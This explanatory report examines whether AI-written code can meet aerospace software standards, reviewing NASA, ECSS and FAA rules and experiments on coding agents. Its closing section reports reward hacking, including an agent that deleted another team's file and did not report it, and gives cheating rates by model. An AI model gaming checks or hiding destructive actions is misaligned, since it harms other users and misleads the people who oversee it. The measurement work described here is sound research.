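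NASA also wants a policy on manual changes. With a rule-based generator, engineers usually change the diagram rather than the code, because the next run would overwrite their edits. With a language model, a small manual correction may be safer than a new run that could alter lines nobody meant to change. But suppose an engineer restores the missing brackets in the spoiler line by hand, and a colleague later asks an agent to make the panels retract when the pilot pushes the thrust levers forward. If the agent starts again from the old prompt, the brackets could disappear, so the team should have it edit the approved file and then compare the two versions line by line.

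The space station programme learned a similar lesson from Matrix X, a conventional code generator. According to NASA's lessons-learned database, serious problems can arise if teams don't control the versions of the tool and the code it generates, or don't test the generated units individually. Manual changes to the code could make these problems worse.

The remaining two items require the manager to describe the limits and allowable scope of generated code in advance, then compare actual use with the plan. The older handbook page suggests setting the scope by how safety-critical and complex the code is, how easily the team can separate it from handwritten code, and whether generating it is worth the cost. For example, a project might allow a language model to write ground tools and data formatting, but not fault protection. Files from a conventional generator are easy to identify. With a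 coding assistant, an engineer may accept anything from half a line to a whole function, and nobody can reliably identify those pieces afterwards, so the project would have to label them as they are added.

A related requirement, SWE-206, gives NASA electronic access to the models, simulations and data that suppliers use as inputs for code generation, so that it can change the inputs to get the code it needs, maintain the software and investigate errors. Prompts are the nearest equivalent for a language model. They would help an investigator understand what the engineers had asked for, but rewording a prompt is a much less dependable way to correct software than changing a symbol in a design diagram.

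If SWE-146 didn't cover language models, AI-written code would count as ordinary developed code and would have to meet every requirement for its class. A supplier who argued for this reading would avoid only the extra duties to validate the model and manage its inputs.

### NASA's guidance on AI

NASA's software handbook has two topics on AI. Topic 7.25, on software engineering, starts from the principle that AI is implemented in software and that software development processes govern it. The more detailed Topic 8.25, *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, contains two passages that seem to conflict. Near the beginning, it recommends that projects limit AI to non-safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved an AI safety case and risk controls. Later, it tells project managers that they "can use AI as safety critical code".

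The passages are compatible if the second describes the exception that the first allows. A project that wants to use AI as safety-critical code must examine its plan for developing, training and testing the AI. It must also explain why it needs AI there and whether anything will check the AI's actions. The words "training" and "actions" suggest that the second passage is about a learned component that runs on the spacecraft, rather than C code written by an AI.

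The first passage is harder to interpret, because it refers to "AI use" in general. The topic covers language models and agents that use tools, and it defines an AI system broadly enough to include a coding agent. It also lists SWE-146 among the requirements that it extends. Its main passages apply as follows:

| Guidance in topic 8.25 | Learned component | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI only where engineers can't write explicit rules | Yes | No, because the result is explicit rules |
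| Expect ordinary code coverage not to apply | Yes | No, because testers can measure MC/DC |
| Monitor the AI for drift and unsafe output in operation | Yes | No, because the model doesn't fly |
| Keep versions of models, prompts and tool definitions | Yes | Yes, for the model that writes the code |
| Require approval before an agent takes certain actions | Yes | Yes, for example before it changes the official code |
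| Avoid safety-critical uses without an approved safety case | Yes | Unclear |

A cautious project team would ask NASA's safety authorities about the last row before letting a model write spoiler logic. If the authorities wanted an AI safety case, it would have to set out the hazards, the measures against them and the remaining risk. For example, an agent might delete a sensor check while tidying up the code, and the measures against this might include a line-by-line comparison and a test with bad sensor data. The team would need much of this evidence anyway to show that it had treated the code like handwritten code.

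The handbook's recommendations are guidance and don't have the force of the directive. Other recent NASA advice also emphasizes AI as a product. For instance, *Using Software Assurance in AI Systems* (2026) discusses the quality of training data and the difficulty of assuring software that behaves probabilistically.

NPR 7150.2D expires on 8 March 2027, and as of December 2026 NASA doesn't appear to have published a successor. Revision D could stay in force past that date, since NASA sometimes keeps old rules in place while it finishes new ones. For example, it extended an interim directive on spaceflight programmes until January 2026 because the next edition of the main document was awaiting approval.

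The next edition would be a natural place to state whether SWE-146 covers language models. The Defense Department already has procedures for AI-assisted software development, though they don't bind NASA. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's guidance on what it calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

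### The European standards

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) brings together the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. It revised its two software standards in April 2025. ECSS-E-ST-40C Revision 1 covers software engineering, and ECSS-Q-ST-80C Revision 2 covers software product assurance. The standards are binding by contract rather than by law, and a customer such as the European Space Agency can adapt them to the mission.

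ECSS grades software from category A, for the most severe consequences, to category D. The grade can be lower if something else, such as a hardware barrier, would prevent the harm. Categories A and B both require full statement and decision coverage, and category A also requires full MC/DC coverage. The supplier and customer agree on the targets for categories C and D. Software in categories A and B also normally needs verification and validation by an independent third party, although the customer can accept less strict independence.

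The product assurance standard has a clause on automatic code generation, which requires testing to achieve the same objectives for generated code as for handwritten code. A supplier that wants to skip some verification or testing because it used a generator must verify and validate the generator at least as thoroughly as the generated code would require. The European approach is closer to DO-178C than to NASA's, because a trusted generator can reduce the checking its output needs. As in aviation, this mainly helps suppliers that use conventional generators. A supplier that used a language model would have to check all the code.

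The supplier's documents must also describe separately how handwritten and generated code are verified. Separating the two is simple when a generator produces whole files, but a coding assistant may have written parts of almost every file. If a supplier can't tell them apart, the practical answer would be to treat the whole file as AI-written and apply the full set of checks.

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) covers learned components, such as an onboard neural network that controls when the spoilers are raised, so it doesn't fill this gap.

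### What a US launch licence covers

A company that launches from the United States without NASA as its customer may not have to follow NASA's directive, but it does need a licence from the FAA. The FAA's rule on computing systems is section 450.141 of the federal aviation and space regulations. The licence authorises an operator to carry out launches or re-entries and does not certify the vehicle. Its safety conditions exist to protect the public and other people's property.

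The rule first requires the operator to identify all software and data that could endanger the public, whether they work as intended, work incorrectly or don't work at all. The operator then grades each item by the severity of the hazard and by how much control the software has over it. Software that destroys a rocket veering towards a town would rank very high. Software that controls the air supply in a capsule might not count at all if its failure would kill the crew but endanger no one else.

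For every item on the list, the operator must write complete and correct safety requirements, implement them, and verify them by a method that suits the grade. If the item is safety-critical, a test team from outside the development organisation must take part. The rule doesn't prescribe MC/DC, a complexity limit or a particular software standard, so an operator is freer to propose its own way of using AI than a NASA contractor or an airliner manufacturer.

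Two of the conditions on the development process are awkward to apply to a language model. One is that the operator must ensure that its development personnel are trained, qualified and capable of doing their jobs. A model isn't personnel, so this presumably applies to the engineers who instruct it and review its code. The other is that nobody may approve their own work. An engineer who writes the prompt and then approves the result may be breaking this rule. The operator could avoid the problem by treating that engineer as the author and having somebody else approve the code.

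The people on board have much less protection. Until 1 January 2028, US law generally bars the FAA from regulating the design or operation of these vehicles to protect their occupants. The FAA can still act against a feature or practice that has caused a serious or fatal injury or created a high risk of one. The operator must test the vehicle's hardware and software together in flight before carrying paying passengers. It must also tell them in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people.

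The same capsule can therefore fly under different software rules. On a mission for NASA, the agency's handbook calls for the Class A requirements and parts of a further standard for human-rated systems. On a private flight, the licence alone would not require the operator to show the FAA that an AI-written cabin-pressure program was safe for passengers if its failure could not endanger the public.

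## How well does AI-written code do against aerospace rules and tasks?

Developers who follow these standards have to check AI-written code in full, so a model is useful to them only if most of its code passes. Few researchers have measured how much does on software resembling flight software. Their experiments cover coding rules, small control programs and the file-handling parts of a satellite's software, and some of the models they tested are more than two years old.

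### Compliance with coding rules

MISRA publishes separate sets of rules for C and C++. The rules discourage constructs that programmers often get wrong, such as mixing signed and unsigned numbers. A static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, can check most of the rules in seconds.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for a C++ program that implements popular checksum algorithms and complies fully with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message, which lets the receiver detect damage in transmission. Each chatbot wrote one program of 52 to 69 lines:

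| Chatbot | Rule violations | Did the program compile? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | No, two errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Yes, with two warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes, with three warnings |

The program with the fewest violations was the only one that didn't compile. The totals also make the code look worse than it was. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 16 were in the code that tested the checksums, including 12 in a single line listing eight bytes of sample data, and only two were in the algorithms themselves. One of these two broke the rule against relying on operator precedence. The spoiler line without brackets has the same weakness, but in the checksum code it did no harm. ChatGPT corrected the other violation when Umer pointed it out.

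In December 2025 Öztop, a master's student at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, ran a similar comparison with newer models, reported in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026). Öztop used GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. (The paper gives the Claude version as 5.5, probably a slip for 4.5, which was current at the time.) Each wrote two C programs three times, for a total of 36 files. The first program calculates CRC16, a very common checksum. The second performs COBS encoding, which removes zero bytes from a message so that a zero can mark where the message ends. COBS is harder because the program has to keep track of positions in memory.

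| Product | CRC16: violations per file | CRC16: worked first time | COBS: violations per file | COBS: worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 | 2 of 3; all after one correction |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 1 of 3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude | 2.3 | 3 of 3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

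On COBS, Claude broke the fewest rules and wrote the least reliable code. Öztop calls this a "compliance paradox" and suggests that Claude may follow the coding standard at the expense of the algorithm. The CRC16 results don't support that explanation, because Claude broke the most rules there and its code always worked. With three files per task, either pattern could be due to chance.

The prompt may also have contributed to Claude's two failures, which put extra zeros into the encoded message. COBS messages normally end with a zero, and the prompt specified zero as the delimiter but also required output without zeros. If the extra zeros were end markers, Claude followed a reasonable reading of an unclear requirement. A static analyser would not have detected the problem either way, because it checks how code is written, not whether it does the right thing.

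The violation counts from the two experiments show little progress between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-4o had 18 violations and GPT-5.2 had one on CRC16, but Öztop's count for GPT-5.2 excludes test code. Without test code, GPT-4o had two violations, in a program that implemented three algorithms and was checked against a different rule set.

The violations don't show much danger either. None of the 36 files broke any of MISRA's "mandatory" rules, which allow no exceptions. In the COBS files, 68 of the 132 violations were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. The models tended to write functions that return early when they detect an error, as most ordinary C programmers do. A developer could name the rule in the prompt or give the model the analyser's list of violations, then document a good reason for any that remained.

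### Control programs on a simulated chip

Flight software has to respond to sensors over time, whereas a checksum program just takes some data and returns a number. In October 2026, researchers from two Spanish universities published a test of how well coding agents write software that responds to sensors (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*). They gave the agents written descriptions of five industrial controllers, and the agents wrote C code for the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller. The researchers simulated the ESP32 along with the tank, heater or pressure vessel it controlled, and used hidden tests to check whether the controller behaved as described.

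Some of the five systems raise the same problems as aerospace systems, though none is from aerospace. One controller regulates the pressure in a vessel with a door. It must keep the vent open until it has valid readings from both the pressure and door sensors. It must also open the vent at once if the door opens, and never run the compressor with the vent open. The one-line spoiler function does not check that its inputs are valid, so an outdated "on ground" reading could raise the panels in the air, just as a stuck switch could.

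The hardest controller cleans water in stages. It filters until three valid readings in a row are clear, waits at least 400 milliseconds for the water to settle, and then drains the tank. If the water turns cloudy again while settling or draining, the controller has to start over.

The researchers ran seven models on each task three times in each of four settings, for 420 runs in total. In the main setting, an agent could build and test its code as often as it liked within an hour but could submit only once. In the others it had no testing tools, or learned after each submission whether it had passed, or also learned what had gone wrong. The table gives the number of passes in 15 runs for the four strongest models:

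| Model | No testing tools | Own tests, one submission | Learns pass or fail | Learns what failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

The best model, gpt-5.4, failed only one of its 15 runs in the main setting. That run was on the water filter, which no other model solved in that setting. But the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 70% to 99%, so 15 runs are too few to establish that the rate is high. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 45 to 50 percentage points. The drop from ten to eight successful runs for gpt-5.4-mini therefore doesn't show that running its own tests made it worse.

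The bottom row of the table better indicates what may go wrong in flight software. The model qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed four times when using its own tests and ten times when given details of what had failed. It could often correct a mistake but seldom found one by itself. This matters because the most dangerous faults in flight software are those that no test has yet exposed, so nobody can give the model details of them.

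Detailed feedback also has a disadvantage, because a model might tailor its code to the particular unit tests it failed. In an earlier experiment with adaptive cruise control for cars, Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, put a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, into a loop of compiling, static analysis, unit tests and simulated driving. They advise withholding the details of failed unit tests from the model for this reason.

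The Qwen models are also relevant to aviation because a developer can run and freeze its own copy of them. All five Qwen models in the Spanish experiment ran on a single graphics card. The best of them, qwen3.5-27B, did about as well as gpt-5.4-mini in the main setting but far worse than gpt-5.4. For now, a developer with similar hardware who wants a frozen model would have to accept one that writes worse code than gpt-5.4.

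OpenAI has released stronger models since gpt-5.4, and they would probably pass more of these tests. But the tests were easier than working with real hardware, because the simulated equipment behaved identically every time and text messages replaced the electrical signals of real sensors. García-Carrasco and colleagues list problems that only real hardware can fully reveal, including sensor jitter, communication delays and odd behaviour at start-up. For an aircraft, the developer would also have to trace the code to its requirements and measure coverage, and the agents had to do neither.

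### Repairing satellite software

In *SatMend*, the closest experiment to real flight software, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) planted faults in components of F Prime and had an agent on the ground repair them across a simulated group of 16 to 64 satellites. F Prime is an open-source framework for spacecraft software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The agent used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol on a low reasoning setting.

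The faulty components stored settings and moved files. For example, one lost count of the bytes in an interrupted transfer, and another moved files in the wrong direction. Some programs had correct code but were in a bad state, so they needed a restart or a restored setting. The agent had to work out which satellites needed which remedy, and it had only ten minutes. Contact with the ground ended after the first 90 seconds, and in four of the six scenarios it didn't resume before the deadline.

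SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty applications. Four published repair methods using the same model restored between 40 and 124. Two sets of fixed rules, like those satellites use to restart failed programs, restored 18 and 36. SatMend restored every application in five scenarios and half of them in the sixth, which had 64 satellites and a fault in the one that relayed messages to the rest.

The figure of 192 counts every restored copy separately, though the copies contained only four faulty versions of the code and two kinds of bad state, repeated across many satellites. Timing also strongly affected the count. When the researchers replayed the same repairs in one scenario but held back the code until all of it was ready, the number of restored applications fell from 32 to eight. Every repair method used the same model, so the large gaps between them mostly reflect how each one organised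 the work, not how well the model programs.

The result is impressive within those limits. Each repaired program had to compile, pass functional checks, and pass checks that nothing else had stopped working. Luo and colleagues report no new malfunctions in any run. In one scenario with 16 satellites, the agent produced working repairs for all four versions within 55 seconds and restored every application within 79 seconds.

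No engineer could review four repairs in 55 seconds, and the full verification that NASA requires for generated code takes far longer than a satellite's pass over a ground station. An operator of cheap satellites might accept automatic checks alone for a file-transfer program, particularly if a separate updater could restore the old version. Relying on those checks alone would be reckless for the software that points the solar panels, and SatMend offers no evidence on that kind of code. SatMend ran each method once per scenario and used programs on a Linux server in place of satellites.

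A search of research papers found no other test of a language model on F Prime, and none on cFS, the flight software framework that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center developed.

### Which mistakes are cheap to catch?

One further experiment helps in sorting the mistakes, although it concerns general C projects and mostly weaker models. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, asked GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B to make 212 small changes to open-source programs, with no second attempt. The mistakes in all these experiments differ a great deal in how easily a developer can find them:

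| Kind of mistake | Example | Cheapest check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken coding rule | A function with several exits (Öztop) | Static analyser |
| Misread interface | A call to a function that doesn't exist (Chong and colleagues) | Compiler |
| Memory error | A pointer calculation that can lead to an invalid address (Öztop) | Static analyser, for many cases |
| Wrong logic | Extra zeros in an encoded message (Öztop) | Test based on a clear requirement |
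| Timing or sequence error | Failure to control the water filter (García-Carrasco and colleagues) | Simulation of the whole process |
| Unrequested addition | A decoder when the prompt asked for an encoder (Öztop) | Tracing code back to requirements |
| Unrequested deletion | Removal of unrelated code (Chong and colleagues) | Comparison with the old version |

The first three kinds of mistake take little effort to catch, because a compiler and an analyser run in seconds and work equally well on code from any author. Developers of flight software already use both, so even a model that made many such mistakes would mainly waste computer time. But these tools don't find every case. A compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, but it accepts a call to the wrong function if the types match.

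Logic errors take more work to catch because somebody must first specify the correct result. In Chong and colleagues' experiment, 13% to 28% of the testable changes failed the projects' existing tests, depending on the model. Many of the failed changes fixed only part of the problem or fixed the wrong thing. People had built up those tests over years, but a new flight function has no tests until engineers derive them from its requirements.

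AI tools can introduce safety problems when they add code beyond what was asked for. In Öztop's experiment, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot both wrote an unrequested COBS decoder. Öztop thinks this helped in testing, because a program can encode a message, decode it and compare the result with the original. But all three violations of the rule against invalid pointer calculations were in decoders, and Öztop considers such violations a critical safety issue.

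Deletions are harder to notice because coverage analysis can't measure code that is gone. Unless an old test exercises what the model removed, someone has to compare the two versions and ask why a line is missing.

Timing is the largest gap in the evidence. The Spanish controllers had to react to missing data within about a second, but none of the experiments on MISRA rules, controllers or satellites measured the code's worst-case running time on a real processor. If a flight computer allows the spoiler function two milliseconds in every 20, a version that usually takes one millisecond but occasionally takes three is wrong, even if its logic is correct. Developers have tools to analyse worst-case timing in human-written code and could use them on AI-written code. Nobody in these experiments reported how often the code would fail.

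The experiments also barely tested whether models confuse units. Suppose the spoiler computer should treat wheels as spinning above 72 knots, as on the A320 at Warsaw, but the sensor reports metres per second. If a model wrote code that compared the reading directly with 72, the computer would not treat the wheels as spinning until they reached 140 knots, about as fast as an airliner lands. The code would compile and satisfy MISRA, and it would also pass its tests if the tester had made the same assumption about the units. Engineers can prevent this by putting the unit into every signal's name, or by giving speeds in different units different types so that the compiler rejects the comparison.

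### Driving Perseverance

AI has already written instructions that a spacecraft carried out. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI, had planned.

Rover drivers on Earth normally study images of the terrain and place a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover then follows them without further help. For the two test drives, Claude did the planning:

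1. JPL's engineers gave Claude the data and experience they had gathered over years of driving the rover.
2. Claude examined images from orbit and data on slopes, and picked out bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own plan and revised it.
4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a language created for earlier Mars rovers.
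5. The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.
6. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes one of those changes. Images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The engineers who ran the trial estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend on planning. Anthropic, which sells the model, published that estimate, but it is plausible for work that is mostly studying images and placing points.

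The stakes were high for the mission, though not for anyone's safety. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never moved again. But Claude's commands were a plan for a single drive, which the rover's existing software carried out, so they were not flight software in the usual sense. A separate onboard program, AutoNav, could steer around obstacles between the waypoints. If Claude had written AutoNav, an error in it could have affected every later drive.

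Two successful drives are little evidence of how often Claude would plan a bad one, but JPL could simulate each plan before sending it, so it didn't have to rely on Claude's record. Planning drives is a good use for AI because the task is slow for people, the result is short enough to review, and a simulator that engineers already trust can test the exact commands the rover will execute. Most flight software is harder to check, because a control program has to handle every situation it may meet, while a route covers only one piece of ground.

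Loupia (2026), in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars*, reported in August that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing the Perseverance rover's routes. The article also says the rover makes nearly all its journeys without direct human control, but it does so using AutoNav, not a language model.

### AI-written code in aircraft and satellites

Companies that build satellites and avionics say much less about their use of AI than JPL does. The satellite operator Loft Orbital wrote in June 2025 that GitHub Copilot helped its developers code faster and more accurately. The company did not identify any Copilot code that had gone into orbit, so the developers may have used it for internal tools, satellite software, or both.

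In February 2026 two employees of Parsons, a US defence contractor, taught an evening class called "Vibe Coding for Space Systems". According to the course description, GSAW's *Evening Session C*, the class would show how they were using AI coding tools on real Defense Department space programmes. GSAW is a workshop on ground systems, and the class title refers to rapid prototyping, so much of this code probably runs on Earth. The description doesn't indicate how critical any of it is.

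Reports of AI in flight are often about learned components rather than AI-written code. The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports that a neural network recently controlled a small satellite's orientation for part of an orbit. This is a critical function because a satellite that faces the wrong way can lose power or contact. The network itself ran on board, so the flight is not evidence about code written by AI.

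News about cockpits also confuses AI that writes code with AI that is part of the product. In *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, Siff (2026) identified more than a dozen companies whose planned products will use AI-written code or have AI process their data. The article counts both groups together, so readers can't tell how many companies are using AI to write code. Its three main examples are PlaneDNA, which analyses maintenance records, Merlin Pilot, a virtual safety pilot meant to lead to autonomous flight, and Daedalean's PilotEye, which uses cameras to look for hazards. An error in PlaneDNA would reach an aircraft only through the mechanics working on it, while errors in the other two could affect a flight directly. In all three, the AI is a feature of the product, and Siff does not identify a certified function with AI-written source code.

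As of December 2026, a search of research papers and general and trade news found no publicly known case of AI-written code in a certified Level A or Level B function. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover avionics manufacturers' own technical publications, and manufacturers have little reason to announce such a case. An engineer could already have accepted a few lines from a coding assistant in a Level A program and put them through the usual reviews and tests without the public knowing, although the authority might know from the project's plans.

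## Can AI also test and review the code?

Developers of flight software can use AI to write tests and review code, but they cannot yet rely on it to replace the people who do this work. Different models often make the same mistakes, and AI agents sometimes make a test pass without doing the task.

This limits how much money AI can save. A search found no well-sourced figure for verification's share of the cost of certified software. The nearest measurement comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), in which student programmers kept work logs. On average they spent 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 hours designing and writing the program, and 26.6 hours, or 56% of the total, debugging and testing it. They did none of the independent reviews, coverage analysis or traceability work that aviation requires.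 An AI that did the design and coding ten times faster would have saved about 14 of the 48 hours, or 30%.

Coding is probably a smaller share of the work on flight software than on other software, because flight software needs much more checking. If coding were 15% of the work, an AI that wrote the code instantly would save only that 15%, minus the time spent getting its mistakes corrected. To save much more, a developer would have to let AI do some of the checking.

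### What independence is for

DO-178C requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, because people who have misread a requirement will probably misread it again when they check their own work. Suppose a designer writes the spoiler requirement carelessly: "The spoilers shall deploy when the system is armed and weight is on the wheels or the wheels are spinning." The designer means that the system must always be armed. A model takes spinning wheels to be enough by themselves, and writes:

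```c
deploy = (armed && weight_on_wheels) || wheels_spinning;
```

The line has brackets, so a static analyser that looks for missing ones reports nothing. The developer then asks the same model to write tests from the requirement, and it interprets the sentence the same way:

| Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Result the model's test expects | Result of the code | What the designer meant |
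|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| False | True | False | Stay down | Stay down | Stay down |
| True | False | False | Stay down | Stay down | Stay down |
| False | True | True | Deploy | Deploy | **Stay down** |

All four tests pass, and they achieve full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. The bottom row describes an ordinary take-off run, with the spoilers not armed and the aircraft rolling on its wheels. The spoiler panels would rise there and destroy the lift the aircraft needs to take off.

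The model followed the rule that tests must come from the requirements, but that did not help because it had misinterpreted the requirement. A separate tester who understood the sentence would have expected the panels to stay down in the bottom row. The test would have failed, and somebody would have asked the designer what the sentence meant.

DO-178C allows a tool to provide independence, so a developer could propose a second model as the tester or reviewer, subject to the rules on tool qualification. But the second model would protect the aircraft only if it didn't make the same mistake as the first.

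### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Knight and Leveson ran their experiment to answer this question about human programmers. At the time, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separately written versions of a program vote on the output. Some advocates thought each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and someone had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

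Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

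Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the students made the same errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can matter when a computer rounds the numbers. Versions from both universities failed on the same inputs, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several mistakes that others had also made. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones.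 If so, the faults that reach a reviewer are also the ones the reviewer is most likely to miss.

Knight and Leveson also warned that their result came from one small program and did not show that voting never works. Some advocates of voting criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

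Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the old specification to 23 models through five coding tools and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
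| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, in a million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', although Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates. But the agents often made the same mistakes as each other. Most of the faulty programs got one or both of two conditions wrong, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different coding tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

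Joint failures were 3.7 times the expected number for the agents and ten times for the students. This comparison understates how closely related the agents' failures were, because one very bad program greatly raised the expected number. Among the Pascal programs alone, at least two failed together on 419 tests, when about three would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting still helped. Across every possible group of three programs, Ron and colleagues found an average of 131 failures, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that improvement came from outvoting the worst program. Excluding it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works very well when only one program makes a mistake, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share.

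### How often do models share errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other kinds of work. Models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. A company can therefore gain some independence by choosing a reviewer model from another developer, but may lose some by choosing the most accurate models for both writing and reviewing the code.

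In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer. Some of the agreement on wrong answers is chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, while a function can be wrong in many more ways.

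*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Forecasting is very different from spoiler logic, but *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes similar results for code. When several models voted on candidate programs, they tended to pick the same plausible wrong answer. AI-written tests also concentrated on the kinds of mistake that models make and neglected the wider range that people make.

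Even a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 faults. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses are faults that the other always misses too. The probability that both miss a fault becomes

0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005

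which is one in 200. If the code had 10,000 faults, this many would remain:

| Number of reviewers | Independent misses | Half the misses in common |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 1 | 50 |
| Three | almost certainly none | 50 |

A second reviewer would cut the remaining faults a hundredfold if its misses were independent of the first's, but with the overlap it only halves them. A third reviewer with the same blind spot catches almost none of the rest.

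A developer can't use the reviewers' separate records to tell these cases apart, because each reviewer finds 99% of faults in both. Telling them apart requires giving both reviewers the same known faults and counting how many both miss. A pair of models may also do well simply because one of them is better at reviewing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares code reviews by the model that wrote the code with reviews by other models, and cautions that the comparison does not separate a reviewer's independence from its ability.

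AI reviewers also object to correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically misjudge correct code when checking it against requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If a programmer changes the correct spoiler line because of a mistaken objection, the review has introduced a fault into the aircraft's software. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore measures whether the program is more correct after the review, and counts the faults a reviewer introduces as well as those it fixes.

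### Passing the test without doing the task

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, as Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines it. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the results from December 2026:

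| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters a great deal. Anyone can download and freeze an open-weight model, but all four in the table cheated much more often than GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a further disadvantage for a developer who wants a frozen model.

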